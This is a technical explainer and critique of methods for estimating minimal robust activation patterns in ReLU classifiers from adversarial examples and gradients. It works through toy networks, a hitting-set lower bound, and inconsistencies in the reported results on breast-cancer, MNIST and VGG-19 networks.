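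With 1,000 neurons and s = 10, the random search needs about 190 verifier calls, compared with about 1,000 for Coarsen. With s = 400, it needs more than 7,000, so it is slower than Coarsen unless it stops before the pattern is minimal. Stopping early is safe because the verifier has already certified the last accepted pattern.

Both searches need a verifier that can handle the network. For larger networks, Geng, Wang and colleagues use adversarial examples and gradients to estimate which neurons must stay fixed.

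## Finding the essential neurons from adversarial examples and gradients

Coarsen and StochCoarsen call a verifier every time they try to free a neuron or a group of neurons. The first version of Geng, Wang and colleagues' paper, from April 2024, also describes two methods that don't use a verifier. Adversarial_Prune records which neurons change state in adversarial examples, and Gradient_Search examines how the margin depends on each neuron. Each method returns a set of neurons, and fixing these in their class-pattern states while freeing all the others gives an estimated region.

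### What makes a neuron essential

Both methods look for essential neurons. A neuron is essential if it is fixed by at least one minimal pattern that comes from coarsening the class pattern. The first version calls these neurons "mandatory", which suggests that every minimal pattern fixes them, but the formal definition requires only one.

The two-input network from the previous section shows the difference. Its neurons are A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), B = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and C = ReLU(x₂ − 1), all off in the class pattern, and its margin is 1.5 − A. It has two minimal patterns, one that fixes only A and one that fixes B and C. All three neurons are therefore essential, although none appears in both patterns.

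Knowing the essential neurons makes the minimal-pattern problem trivial only if there is a single minimal pattern, although Geng, Wang and colleagues state the claim without this condition. In this example, fixing all three essential neurons gives a robust pattern that isn't minimal. Knowing these neurons would still save work, because Coarsen could free all the others at once and then test only the essential ones.

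### Adversarial_Prune

Adversarial_Prune takes the network, training inputs from one class, and an attack. Geng, Wang and colleagues use PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The method has five steps:

1. Learn the class pattern by voting, and start with an empty set of neurons.
2. Attack a training input.
3. Run the network on the adversarial example and record which neurons are on.
4. Compare these states with the class pattern, and add every fixed neuron whose state differs.
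5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other training inputs, then return the set.

The method's only settings are the voting threshold δ and those of the attack. Apart from the attacks, it needs one forward pass per training input.

In the running example, F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), suppose the training inputs are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and 1.2, and δ = 0.9. All ten inputs turn the first neuron on, and nine leave the second off, so the class pattern is (on, off). A successful attack must end above 1.25, where both neurons are on. These activations differ from the class pattern only at the second neuron, so Adversarial_Prune returns only that neuron. This is correct because the only minimal pattern is (free, off).

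The published pseudocode does not check whether the attack succeeded. If an attack on this network stopped at 1.1, which the network classifies correctly, step 4 would still add the second neuron. That would be right in this case, but in general a correctly classified input is no evidence that a neuron must stay fixed, so the algorithm should ignore failed attacks.

### What one adversarial example settles

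Geng, Wang and colleagues explain the method with a network of four neurons. A pattern requires each neuron to be on or off, or leaves it free, so there are 81 possible patterns. Suppose an adversarial example puts the neurons in the states (on, off, on, off). Every pattern that matches this example fails. There are 16 of these, because each neuron can either have its state from the example or be free.

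Suppose that (on, off, free, on) is a robust pattern. The adversarial example differs from it only at the fourth neuron, so if that neuron were freed, the pattern would include the example. The fourth neuron must therefore stay fixed in this pattern and in every robust pattern obtained by coarsening it. At least one of these patterns is minimal, so the fourth neuron is essential.

Two disagreements settle less. Take the robust pattern (on, on, free, on) and an adversarial example in which the second and fourth neurons are both off. Freeing both neurons would let the example in, but freeing only one would not. Geng, Wang and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: both neurons are essential, only the second is, or only the fourth is. If the first neuron stays on, the answer depends on which other misclassified inputs exist:

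| Misclassified inputs that contradict only one of the two neurons | Neurons that a minimal pattern fixes | Essential |
|---|---|---|
| none | either the second or the fourth | both |
| some contradict only the second | the second | the second |
| some contradict only the fourth | the fourth | the fourth |
| some contradict only the second, others only the fourth | the second and the fourth together | both |

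"Both essential" can thus mean that a robust pattern needs both neurons or that either one is enough. We cannot distinguish between the four rows from a single example, so Adversarial_Prune collects both neurons.

### Whether the collected set is an upper bound

Geng, Wang and colleagues call the collected set an upper bound on the essential neurons. In the published version of 2025, they also say that the method gives "a reliable upper bound" on the size of a minimal pattern. Both claims hold if the class pattern is robust and the method has every adversarial example. These examples are all the inputs that the network assigns to another class, however far they are from the data. If the pattern is intersected with a ball, only the inputs in the ball count.

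Let D(x′) be the set of neurons at which a misclassified input x′ contradicts the class pattern, and let U be the union of these sets over all misclassified inputs.

To show that U contains every essential neuron, take any neuron n that a minimal pattern Q fixes. Freeing n makes Q non-robust, so some misclassified input x′ matches the freed pattern. Since Q is robust, x′ does not match Q, so x′ must differ from Q at n. Q fixes n in the same state as the class pattern, so x′ also differs from the class pattern at n. Hence n belongs to D(x′), and so to U.

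The pattern that fixes the neurons in U is robust because no misclassified input matches it. Any misclassified input x′ fails to match the class pattern, which is robust, so D(x′) contains at least one neuron. That neuron is also in U, so x′ contradicts the pattern on U. Coarsening this pattern further eventually leads to a minimal pattern, so it is at least as large as some minimal pattern.

This second argument fails if the class pattern is not robust. A misclassified input that matches the class pattern has an empty D(x′), so it adds nothing to U. It also matches every coarser pattern, so Adversarial_Prune would return an unsafe region no matter how many examples it was given.

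One example for each combination of neuron states in which the network makes a mistake is enough for the proof, because D(x′) depends only on which neurons are on. But making sure that no combination is missing is as hard as verifying the class pattern's robustness, since a missing combination could match the pattern.

With the examples that an attack happens to find, both claims can fail. Consider a third one-input network,

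K(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x − 2),

with training inputs between 0 and 1. Both neurons are off for these inputs, and the margin is 1 throughout the class pattern's region, which runs from −2 to 1. The network makes mistakes above 1.5, where the first neuron is on, and below −2.5, where the second is on. A robust pattern therefore has to keep both neurons off.

An attack that always found the nearest adversarial example would end just above x = 1.5 whichever training input it started from, because the other boundary is at least 2.5 away from every training input. Adversarial_Prune would then collect only the first neuron and miss an essential one, so its set would be smaller than the only minimal pattern. Its estimated region would also contain x = −3, where the margin is −1.

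A better minimum-norm attack does not help here. The nearest adversarial example determines the radius of a ball, but finding a pattern also requires examples from the far sides of its region. The method also missed neurons this way in practice, finding 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern on a small breast-cancer classifier.

However, a small sample can be enough if it is varied. For each neuron in a minimal pattern, some misclassified input contradicts the pattern at that neuron alone. If the pattern has s neurons, s such inputs, one for each neuron, are enough for Adversarial_Prune to collect the whole pattern. Any other neurons it collects only shrink the region, so the result is still robust. Attacks are not especially likely to find these inputs, though, because they minimise the distance or the margin, not the number of neurons that switch.

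If a verifier proves that the collected pattern is robust, the pattern's size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest robust pattern. The proof does not show that this bound is tight, although the 2025 version calls a verified set "a tight upper bound for the global minimum", or that the set contains every essential neuron. In the two-input network, suppose that the attack finds only (3, 0), where A and B are on. Adversarial_Prune then collects A and B. The pattern that keeps both off is robust and has size two, but the smallest robust pattern has size one, and the collected set lacks C, which is essential.

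### Hitting sets and a lower bound

A finite sample gives a firm bound in one direction, even though the collected set can be too small or too large. A set of neurons *hits* a collection of other sets if it shares at least one neuron with each of them. A robust pattern must differ from every misclassified input on at least one neuron it fixes, so the neurons it fixes must hit every set D(x′). Conversely, a pattern whose fixed neurons hit all of these sets is robust. The minimal patterns are therefore the minimal hitting sets, from which no neuron can be removed without leaving some D(x′) unhit.

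In the two-input network, an input is misclassified when x₁ + x₂ is above 2.5. A is then on, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is above 1, so the possible sets D(x′) are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. The sets {A} and {B, C} each hit all three. No proper subset of either does, and these are exactly the two minimal patterns.

This is an instance of a duality that goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on finding faulty components in a system. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev et al., 2020) proves a version of it for explanations of a classifier's answers. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that guarantee the answer if their values are fixed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the answer if allowed to vary. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

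*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related duality for explanations that hold over the whole input space. It resembles activation patterns more closely because it does not start from one particular input. Each explanation must be inconsistent with every counterexample in at least one feature, just as a robust pattern must contradict every misclassified input in at least one neuron.

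These results are about input features, but applying them to neurons is a safe inference because the argument for patterns above requires only that each fixed neuron either agrees or disagrees with an input.

The duality also explains why Adversarial_Prune can collect too many neurons even when it has every adversarial example. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. For patterns, this means a neuron is essential exactly when it belongs to some D(x′) that contains no smaller D(x′). In the third row of the table above, the sets are {fourth} and {second, fourth}. The second neuron is not essential, because the only set it belongs to contains the smaller set {fourth}, but Adversarial_Prune includes it because it takes the union of the sets.

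With a finite sample, every robust pattern must still include at least one neuron from each set found so far. The size of the smallest set of neurons that does this is therefore a lower bound on the size of any robust pattern. Suppose the class pattern fixes four neurons and four adversarial examples contradict it at {4}, {2, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The set {3, 4} includes a neuron from each of these sets, and no single neuron is in all of them, so every robust pattern fixes at least two neurons. Adversarial_Prune would return all four neurons.

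More examples can raise the bound but never lower it. If a fifth example contradicts the pattern at {1, 2}, the bound rises to three, because the set must include neuron 4 and no other single neuron hits all of {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2}. The pattern that fixes the neurons in the smallest hitting set is just as unproven as Adversarial_Prune's, because unseen adversarial examples may match it.

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can find one in practice. Counting sets that share no neurons takes less computation and gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest hitting set. If no two of ten sets D(x′) share a neuron, any robust pattern fixes at least ten neurons.

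The most useful adversarial examples contradict the class pattern at few neurons, because each example proves only that at least one of the neurons where it contradicts the pattern must stay fixed. If there is just one such neuron, every robust pattern must fix it. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves the corresponding result for single input features and uses a verifier to check whether letting a given set of features vary can change the network's answer. For patterns, one could instead free a single neuron of the class pattern and attack the network inside the enlarged region. A successful attack would prove that the neuron has to stay fixed, but a failed attack would not prove that it can be freed.

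Moving an adversarial example back towards the training input can also reduce the number of disagreements. In the two-input network, suppose an attack from (0.9, 0) returns (3, 3), which disagrees with the class pattern at all three neurons. The point (1.57, 0.96), about a third of the way from the training input to (3, 3), is still misclassified but disagrees with the pattern only at A and B. If the training input matches the class pattern, moving back cannot add a disagreement in the first layer, because each neuron there switches at most once along a straight line. Neurons in deeper layers may switch several times, so moving back can add disagreements there.

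If a verifier is available, hitting sets can also be used to find a robust pattern with the fewest fixed neurons. Each round finds a smallest hitting set for the known examples and uses the verifier to check whether the corresponding pattern is robust. If it isn't, the verifier's counterexample gives another set to hit, and the procedure repeats. If it is, no robust pattern can be smaller, because this pattern's size equals the lower bound. Coarsen doesn't guarantee this, but the hitting-set procedure has to solve an NP-hard problem in every round and may need a great many rounds.

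### Gradient_Search

Gradient_Search uses the training data directly instead of attacking it. For each training input, it computes the margin, the state of every neuron, and the gradient of the margin with respect to each neuron's output. It then applies one of two rules to each neuron that the class pattern fixes:

- If the neuron is off in the class pattern, mark it when data that turn it on have a small margin and a steep gradient with respect to it.
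- If the neuron is on in the class pattern, mark it when the network misclassifies data that turn it off.

The rules differ because a neuron that is off always outputs zero, while one that is on can output any positive number. If turning a neuron off causes mistakes, they may appear directly in the data. But turning a neuron on slightly may be harmless even if a larger output would change the answer. The gradient is meant to detect this, so the margin must slope downward as the neuron's output grows. The method needs thresholds for the margin and the slope, but Geng, Wang and colleagues do not give values for either.

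With the ten training inputs from before, Gradient_Search gives the same answer as Adversarial_Prune on the running example if a margin below 0.5 counts as small and a slope steeper than 1 counts as steep. The input 1.2 turns the second neuron on, and the margin there is 0.2, with a slope of −3 with respect to that neuron's output, so the method marks the second neuron. None of the ten inputs turns the first neuron off, so it stays unmarked.

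This applies the first-order estimate of distance to a neuron's output instead of the input. At x = 1.2, dividing the margin by the slope gives an estimate that the second neuron's output must rise by 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067 to reach the boundary. The actual rise is 0.05, because moving the input to 1.25 also increases the first neuron's output, which lowers the margin further. In a larger network, there may be no input that changes only one neuron's output, so the estimate can describe a change that never happens.

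The result also depends heavily on the data. Without the input 1.2, no training input turns the second neuron on, so Gradient_Search returns an empty set. The estimated pattern is then (free, free), which covers every input, including the misclassified ones. Every neuron is also left free on any network when δ = 1 and the only data are the inputs used to compute the pattern, because every input then matches the pattern at every fixed neuron and neither rule can mark a neuron as essential.

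Gradient_Search can also mark neurons that aren't essential. The earlier network G(x) = 1.1 − ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1) has a margin of at least 0.1 everywhere, so it needs no fixed neurons. Suppose nine training inputs are below 0 and one is 0.9, with δ = 0.9 again. The class pattern is (off, off). At 0.9 the first neuron is on, the margin is 0.2 and the slope is −1, so a slope threshold of 0.5 would mark the neuron. If the slope stayed at −1, the margin would reach zero at x = 1.1, but the second neuron turns on at x = 1 and the margin rises again. Adversarial_Prune would correctly return an empty set here, as long as it ignored failed attacks.

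For Adversarial_Prune, a complete set of adversarial examples is enough to guarantee a robust pattern. Gradient_Search has no such guarantee, even if its data include every possible input. In the two-input network with margin 1.5 − A, for example, suppose half the inputs that vote on the class pattern lie near (0, 0) and half near (0.8, 0.8). A is off for the first half and on for the second, so the vote leaves it free and fixes B and C as off. This class pattern is robust, because both inputs are at most 1 when B and C are off, which keeps the margin at 0.5 or more. Neither B nor C can be free, since (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both misclassified.

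B and C matter only because keeping them off restricts the inputs, which in turn limits A. The margin does not depend on B or C, so its gradient with respect to each is zero everywhere, and Gradient_Search never marks them. It returns an empty set, which gives a pattern that isn't robust. Adversarial_Prune needs only two examples to get this right: (3, 0) contradicts the pattern at B alone, and (0, 3) contradicts it at C alone.

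### What later versions keep

The first version recommends taking only the neurons that both methods return. This removes some unnecessary neurons, but it can also remove essential ones. In the example just given, the intersection is empty even though Adversarial_Prune's set is correct.

The intersection makes more sense as the starting point for Sample_Refine, another search that Geng, Wang and colleagues describe. Sample_Refine adds neurons one at a time, choosing those that appear most often in randomly sampled patterns that a verifier accepts. It may add an essential neuron missing from the starting set, but it never removes neurons, so any unnecessary ones stay.

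Later versions rename Adversarial_Prune to OptAdvPrune and no longer describe Gradient_Search. In the 2025 version, Gradient_Search appears only as a row in an appendix table of results.

OptAdvPrune can also work with a verifier. If the verifier rejects the collected pattern, the method samples more adversarial examples and tries again until the verifier accepts. New examples from an attack may not add any neurons to the set, because they may contradict the class pattern only at neurons already in it.

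Using the verifier's own counterexamples would guarantee that each rejection adds at least one neuron. If the class pattern is robust, no counterexample can match it, so a counterexample that matches the collected pattern must contradict the class pattern at a neuron that the method has not yet collected. A class pattern with 700 fixed neurons would therefore need at most 701 verifier calls, provided that every call finished.

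OptAdvPrune has to stop without this check when a network is too large for a verifier. Geng, Wang and colleagues use it without the check on the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier.

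## How estimated activation patterns compare with verified ones

Geng and colleagues compared estimated patterns with Coarsen's on two networks that the verifier Marabou could handle, a breast-cancer classifier and an MNIST network. They then applied the estimators to VGG-19. The figures below come from the published 2025 version where possible. That version omits Gradient_Search's results on the two smaller networks, so those come from the first version.

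### A breast-cancer classifier

The breast-cancer network has four layers of 32 neurons and sorts tumours into two classes, labelled 0 and 1. It classifies 95.61% of test cases correctly. Geng and colleagues learned the class patterns with a voting threshold of δ = 0.95. These are the results for label 0:

| Method | Fixed neurons | Verifier calls | Test cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.40% |
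| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.35% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.34% |
| Adversarial_Prune | 61 | 1 | 89.37% |
| Gradient_Search | 43 | – | – |

Adversarial_Prune found 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern. (The first version gives 25 as the number that the two estimators found together, so Gradient_Search's own share is unclear.)

Precision is the share of an estimator's neurons that are also in Coarsen's pattern, and recall is the share of Coarsen's neurons that the estimator also includes. Adversarial_Prune had a precision of 25/61, or 41%, and a recall of 25/31, or 81%. Picking 61 of the class pattern's 102 neurons at random would include 18 or 19 of Coarsen's 31 on average, so the adversarial examples were informative. But Adversarial_Prune also kept many neurons that Coarsen could free. For label 1, it returned 54 neurons, including 25 of Coarsen's 32, for a precision of 46% and a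 recall of 78%.

These scores treat Coarsen's pattern as the right answer, but it may be one of many minimal patterns. The network seems to have at least two for label 0. Marabou proved the 61-neuron pattern robust on the first call, so coarsening that pattern further would lead to a minimal pattern without any of the six neurons that Adversarial_Prune missed. Coarsen's pattern contains all six. The only other explanation for this difference is that Coarsen could have freed all six but its verifier calls timed out.

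If there are two minimal patterns, the six neurons missing from Adversarial_Prune's set are essential by definition, so the set is not an upper bound on the essential neurons. Its size is still an upper bound on the size of the smallest robust pattern, but a loose one, because Coarsen's pattern is about half as large.

Precision and recall can also be misleading. In the earlier two-input network with margin 1.5 − A, Coarsen may return the pattern that fixes B and C. An estimator that returned a pattern fixing only A would then score zero on both measures, even though its pattern is robust and fixes one fewer neuron.

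### An MNIST network

The MNIST network has four layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers set δ to 0.99. For digit 0, the estimates compare with Coarsen's 480 neurons as follows:

| Method | Fixed neurons | Shared with Coarsen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class pattern | 751 | 480 | 64% | 100% |
| Adversarial_Prune | 618 | 445 | 72% | 93% |
| Gradient_Search | 195 | 160 | 82% | 33% |

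Adversarial_Prune had high recall, but it kept 618 neurons, or 82% of the class pattern, and a random choice of that many would have included about 395 of the 480 neurons in Coarsen's pattern. Gradient_Search was more selective. Its 195 neurons included 160 of Coarsen's, compared with about 125 for a random choice of the same size, but it missed two-thirds of Coarsen's pattern. Those 195 neurons could still contain a different minimal pattern, which only a verifier could establish.

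Coarsen's pattern is also a less reliable reference on this network, because some of its neurons may have stayed fixed only as a result of timeouts. Geng and colleagues do not report how many of the 480 this affects. If a longer search could free some of them, the reference pattern would contain fewer neurons, and the precision of both estimators would stay the same or fall.

### Finishing with a verifier

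On MNIST, the researchers also ran the version of Adversarial_Prune that continues until a verifier accepts the pattern. The table gives the number of fixed neurons, with verifier calls in brackets:

| Digit | Class pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | Adversarial_Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 (1) | 480 (751) | 532 (33) | 618 (15) |
| 1 | 745 (1) | 491 (745) | 559 (27) | 630 (18) |
| 4 | 712 (1) | 506 (712) | 562 (25) | 699 (21) |

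With the limit of five minutes per call, 751 calls take up to 63 hours and 15 calls take up to 75 minutes. This saving is large compared with Coarsen but small compared with StochCoarsen. On digit 4, Adversarial_Prune needed only four fewer calls than StochCoarsen, but it freed 13 neurons of the class pattern, while StochCoarsen freed 150.

StochCoarsen therefore seems the better choice on a network like this one, where a verifier can complete a few dozen queries. Adversarial_Prune has a clearer advantage on the breast-cancer network, where it needed one verifier call for label 0 and three for label 1, compared with 47 and 41 for StochCoarsen.

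According to the 2025 version, Coarsen's patterns matched 97.45% to 98.78% of the test images of their digits. StochCoarsen's matched about 93% to 94%. The patterns cover more unseen data than certified balls, which covered none of the test images, but the exact gain over the class patterns is uncertain because the published coverage figures contradict one another.

### Inconsistent figures

Coarsening a pattern cannot lower its coverage. Yet Geng and colleagues write that Adversarial_Prune "incurs a 5% drop in coverage" on MNIST, while their main results show an increase of 9 to 15 percentage points. Their appendix has another set of figures, some of which do show a drop. It lists them under other digits, but with the same pattern sizes and numbers of verifier calls as for digits 0, 1 and 4. The two sets of test coverage are:

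| Digit in the main results | Pattern | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Class pattern | 71.51% | 80.51% |
| 0 | Adversarial_Prune | 81.32% | 71.32% |
| 1 | Class pattern | 70.11% | 85.11% |
| 1 | Adversarial_Prune | 85.51% | 76.51% |
| 4 | Class pattern | 75.24% | 80.24% |
| 4 | Adversarial_Prune | 84.12% | 84.12% |

In every row, the digits after the decimal point are the same in both columns. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to match this way, and the researchers do not explain the match.

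Geng and colleagues reported in 2023 that the class pattern of digit 1 had 84% coverage, which is close to the appendix's 85.11% and far from the 70.11% in the main results. Covering 966 of the 1,135 test images would give 85.11%, but no whole number of images gives 70.11%. The appendix therefore seems more accurate for the class pattern. But its 76.51% for Adversarial_Prune cannot be right if that pattern is a coarsening of the same class pattern, so neither column reliably shows how much coverage Adversarial_Prune gains.

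In the appendix, the sizes, verifier calls and coverage are also identical within each of three pairs of digits (2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 5 and 9). Different digits are very unlikely to produce identical results for four methods, so these rows should not count as separate experiments.

Other discrepancies probably arose when the researchers removed Gradient_Search from the text. In a preprint where Adversarial_Prune is already called OptAdvPrune, Geng and colleagues report 43 neurons for OptAdvPrune on label 0 of the breast-cancer network in the text but 61 in the table. The 43 is Gradient_Search's result in the first version. They corrected it to 61 in the 2025 version, but they still attribute both numbers in "445 and 160" of Coarsen's 480 neurons on MNIST to OptAdvPrune, although the 160 is Gradient_Search's result.

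The breast-cancer coverage figures are based on few cases. For label 0, the percentages for the class pattern and Coarsen's pattern are consistent with 35 and 41 matches in a test set of 43 cases. Adversarial_Prune's 89.37% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 43, although 38 matches would give 88.37%.

### Measuring the size of a region

Coverage depends on the available data, so the researchers also tried to measure the regions themselves. They could do this directly on a two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks recommend a turn or no action. The slice shows a head-on encounter. In the 2025 version, the pattern for "weak left" covered 21.37% of the area, and coarsening a few neurons raised this to 54.43%.

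In the preprint, the corresponding increase was only from 26.36% to 32.43%. Coarsening enlarged the region in both versions, but by a factor of 1.2 in the preprint and 2.5 in the other version. In the preprint, Geng and colleagues also found that balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the "weak left" region, while one pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.61%.

Areas are hard to measure with more inputs. Computing the exact volume of a polyhedron is already NP-hard, and a pattern's region may not even be convex. The researchers therefore estimate its volume with a box:

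1. Take the training inputs that match the pattern. Choose as the centre the one whose furthest neighbour among them, in L∞, is as near as possible.
2. From the centre, change one coordinate at a time, in each direction, until the input no longer matches the pattern. A binary search finds how far this is.
3. Use these distances as the sides of the box and multiply the widths together.

The estimated volumes, relative to the class pattern, were:

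| Network and class | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | Adversarial_Prune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 10⁵ | 10² | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 10⁸ | 10⁵ | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10² |

These factors look enormous because a volume multiplies the widths in every dimension. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so a box only 2.4% wider in each of them has about 10⁸ times the volume, and a box 0.6% wider has about 10² times the volume. The breast-cancer data have 30 inputs, so a box with 10⁵ times the volume is about 47% wider in each. Measured by width per input, the patterns on the breast-cancer network grew far more than those on MNIST, although their volume ratios are smaller.

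The box can also miss the growth altogether. Consider the two-input network again, with neurons A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), B = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and C = ReLU(x₂ − 1), all off at (0, 0). Let both inputs range from −2 to 2 and put the centre at (0, 0). Along either axis, the first neurons switch at 1, whichever pattern is used:

| Neurons kept off | True area | Area of the box |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 8.5 | 9 |
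| B and C | 9 | 9 |
| A | 11.5 | 9 |

The estimate is the same for all three because the search changes only one input at a time. It doesn't check the corners of the box, which may lie outside the region, and it misses any part of the region that extends diagonally beyond the box.

These errors can be extreme with more inputs. Suppose ten inputs each range from 0 to 1 and a pattern requires their sum to be at most 1. A box grown from zero fills the whole input space, although the pattern's region takes up only about one part in 3.6 million of it.

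Geng and colleagues warn that a centre in a corner of the region would strongly bias the result. Coarsening a pattern can move the centre, because more training inputs match the coarser pattern, so part of a volume ratio may come from that move. The binary search can also skip over a gap in the region along an axis and return a point beyond it. The volume ratios therefore roughly indicate growth along the axes but don't reliably measure volume.

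### VGG-19

On VGG-19, the researchers studied only the 8,192 fully connected neurons, and no verifier could check the resulting patterns. The patterns don't cover the convolutional layers, which contain about 15 million more ReLUs for an ordinary 224 × 224 image. A verifier would have to allow each of those to be either active or inactive.

The researchers chose the five largest classes, with about 1,000 training and 350 test images each. The table gives the number of fixed neurons, followed by the share of test images that match:

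| Class | Class pattern | Adversarial_Prune | Gradient_Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978; 39.42% | 1,863; 39.42% | 611; 53.30% |
| Labrador retriever | 691; 39.61% | 661; 41.28% | 572; 87.01% |
| Acorn squash | 1,003; 29.23% | 823; 25.68% | 301; 52.40% |
| Confectionery | 878; 33.84% | 845; 23.07% | 256; 44.23% |
| Stone wall | 971; 31.54% | 865; 39.61% | 260; 54.90% |

For acorn squash and confectionery, Adversarial_Prune's patterns fix fewer neurons than the class patterns but match fewer images. As on MNIST, this means that neither pattern can be a coarsening of the other.

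Gradient_Search has the highest coverage for every class, but this is not evidence that its patterns are better. Freeing neurons raises coverage whether or not the region stays robust, and a pattern with every neuron free would cover all the images, including the misclassified ones. A verifier kept the search from freeing too many neurons on the smaller networks, but there was no such check on VGG-19.

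### The Grad-CAM maps

Geng and colleagues could not verify these patterns, so they looked for indirect evidence that the neurons matter. They used Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the last convolutional layer to highlight the parts of an image on which the score depends most. They removed every fully connected neuron that the pattern leaves free, recomputed the gradient and compared the new map with the original.

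The class pattern and Adversarial_Prune's pattern produced nearly the same highlights as the full network. Patterns for a different class highlighted different parts of the image. The researchers cite several studies that link robustness to interpretable features, and they regard the maps as "strong evidence" that the selected neurons may also explain the model's robustness.

The maps suggest that a small share of the fully connected neurons carries most of the information about where the object is. But Adversarial_Prune freed only 4% to 18% of the neurons in each class pattern, so it is unsurprising that the two patterns produced similar maps. Comparing them with maps from equally large random subsets of the class pattern would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

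The maps are also weak evidence about robustness, because each one shows how the network processes one image, while robustness depends on whether any misclassified image matches the pattern. Different highlights also don't prove that the regions of two classes don't overlap, although the researchers suggest they do. The earlier test for overlap would be more direct, since it looks for a neuron that one pattern marks on and the other marks off.

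### Rejected adversarial examples

The second test on VGG-19 checked whether adversarial examples still matched the patterns. The researchers selected images that the network classified correctly and that matched the pattern for their class, on average about 40% of the training images. For each image, they generated 100 adversarial examples with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. None of these matched the class patterns or the estimated minimal ones.

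Geng and colleagues treat this as an attempt to refute the patterns, since a single adversarial example that matched a pattern would have proved it non-robust. They argue that patterns which pass the test can already serve as "empirical certificates" or as a defence while formal verification remains infeasible. They also point to earlier work that used activation patterns to detect unfamiliar inputs while a network was running.

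This is a reasonable first test, and with about 1,000 training images per class and 40% of them selected, each class would have had about 40,000 adversarial examples per attack. But the attacks were designed to change the network's answer, regardless of which neurons switched along the way, so nothing steered them toward a matching image.

An image also fails to match if even one fixed neuron is in the wrong state, and the smallest of Adversarial_Prune's patterns on VGG-19 fixes 661 neurons. If each of those neurons had a 99% chance of being in the right state for an adversarial image, independently of the others, the image would match the pattern only about 0.13% of the time. Real neurons are not independent, but Adversarial_Prune's patterns are strict enough that they rejected between 59% and 77% of the test images, which were genuine photographs of the right class. A defence that accepted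 only matching images would have to send all the rejected photographs to a person or another classifier.

Part of the result also follows from how Adversarial_Prune works. If the class pattern rejects an example used to build the estimated pattern, the estimated pattern rejects it too, because the method keeps the neurons at which the example and the class pattern disagree. The researchers used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both to build the patterns and to test them, and they appear to have used training images for both. Even if the test examples were new, they were probably similar to the ones used to build the patterns. The class patterns' success is not separate evidence, because a class pattern rejects every example that a coarser pattern made from it rejects.

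An unsafe pattern can pass this test, as in the earlier one-input network K(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x − 2). If attacks always find the nearest adversarial example, Adversarial_Prune keeps only the constraint that the first neuron is off. The resulting pattern excludes every example these attacks produce, however many times they run, but it still includes the misclassified inputs below −2.5.

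A stronger test would attack the pattern as well as the classifier. If t_i is the number that fixed neuron i receives, an attack could minimise

F(x′) + λ · (sum of max(0, t_i) over neurons marked off + sum of max(0, −t_i) over neurons marked on),

where λ is a positive weight. The added terms penalise the attack for every neuron in the wrong state, and they have useful gradients because they depend on the neuron's input instead of its output. On K, such an attack with random starts over a wide range would find the errors below −2.5, since the margin slopes down towards them from −2. Any misclassified image with a penalty of zero would refute the pattern, apart from ties at exactly zero. A failure would still prove nothing, but it would be better evidence than the rejection of examples that never aimed to match.
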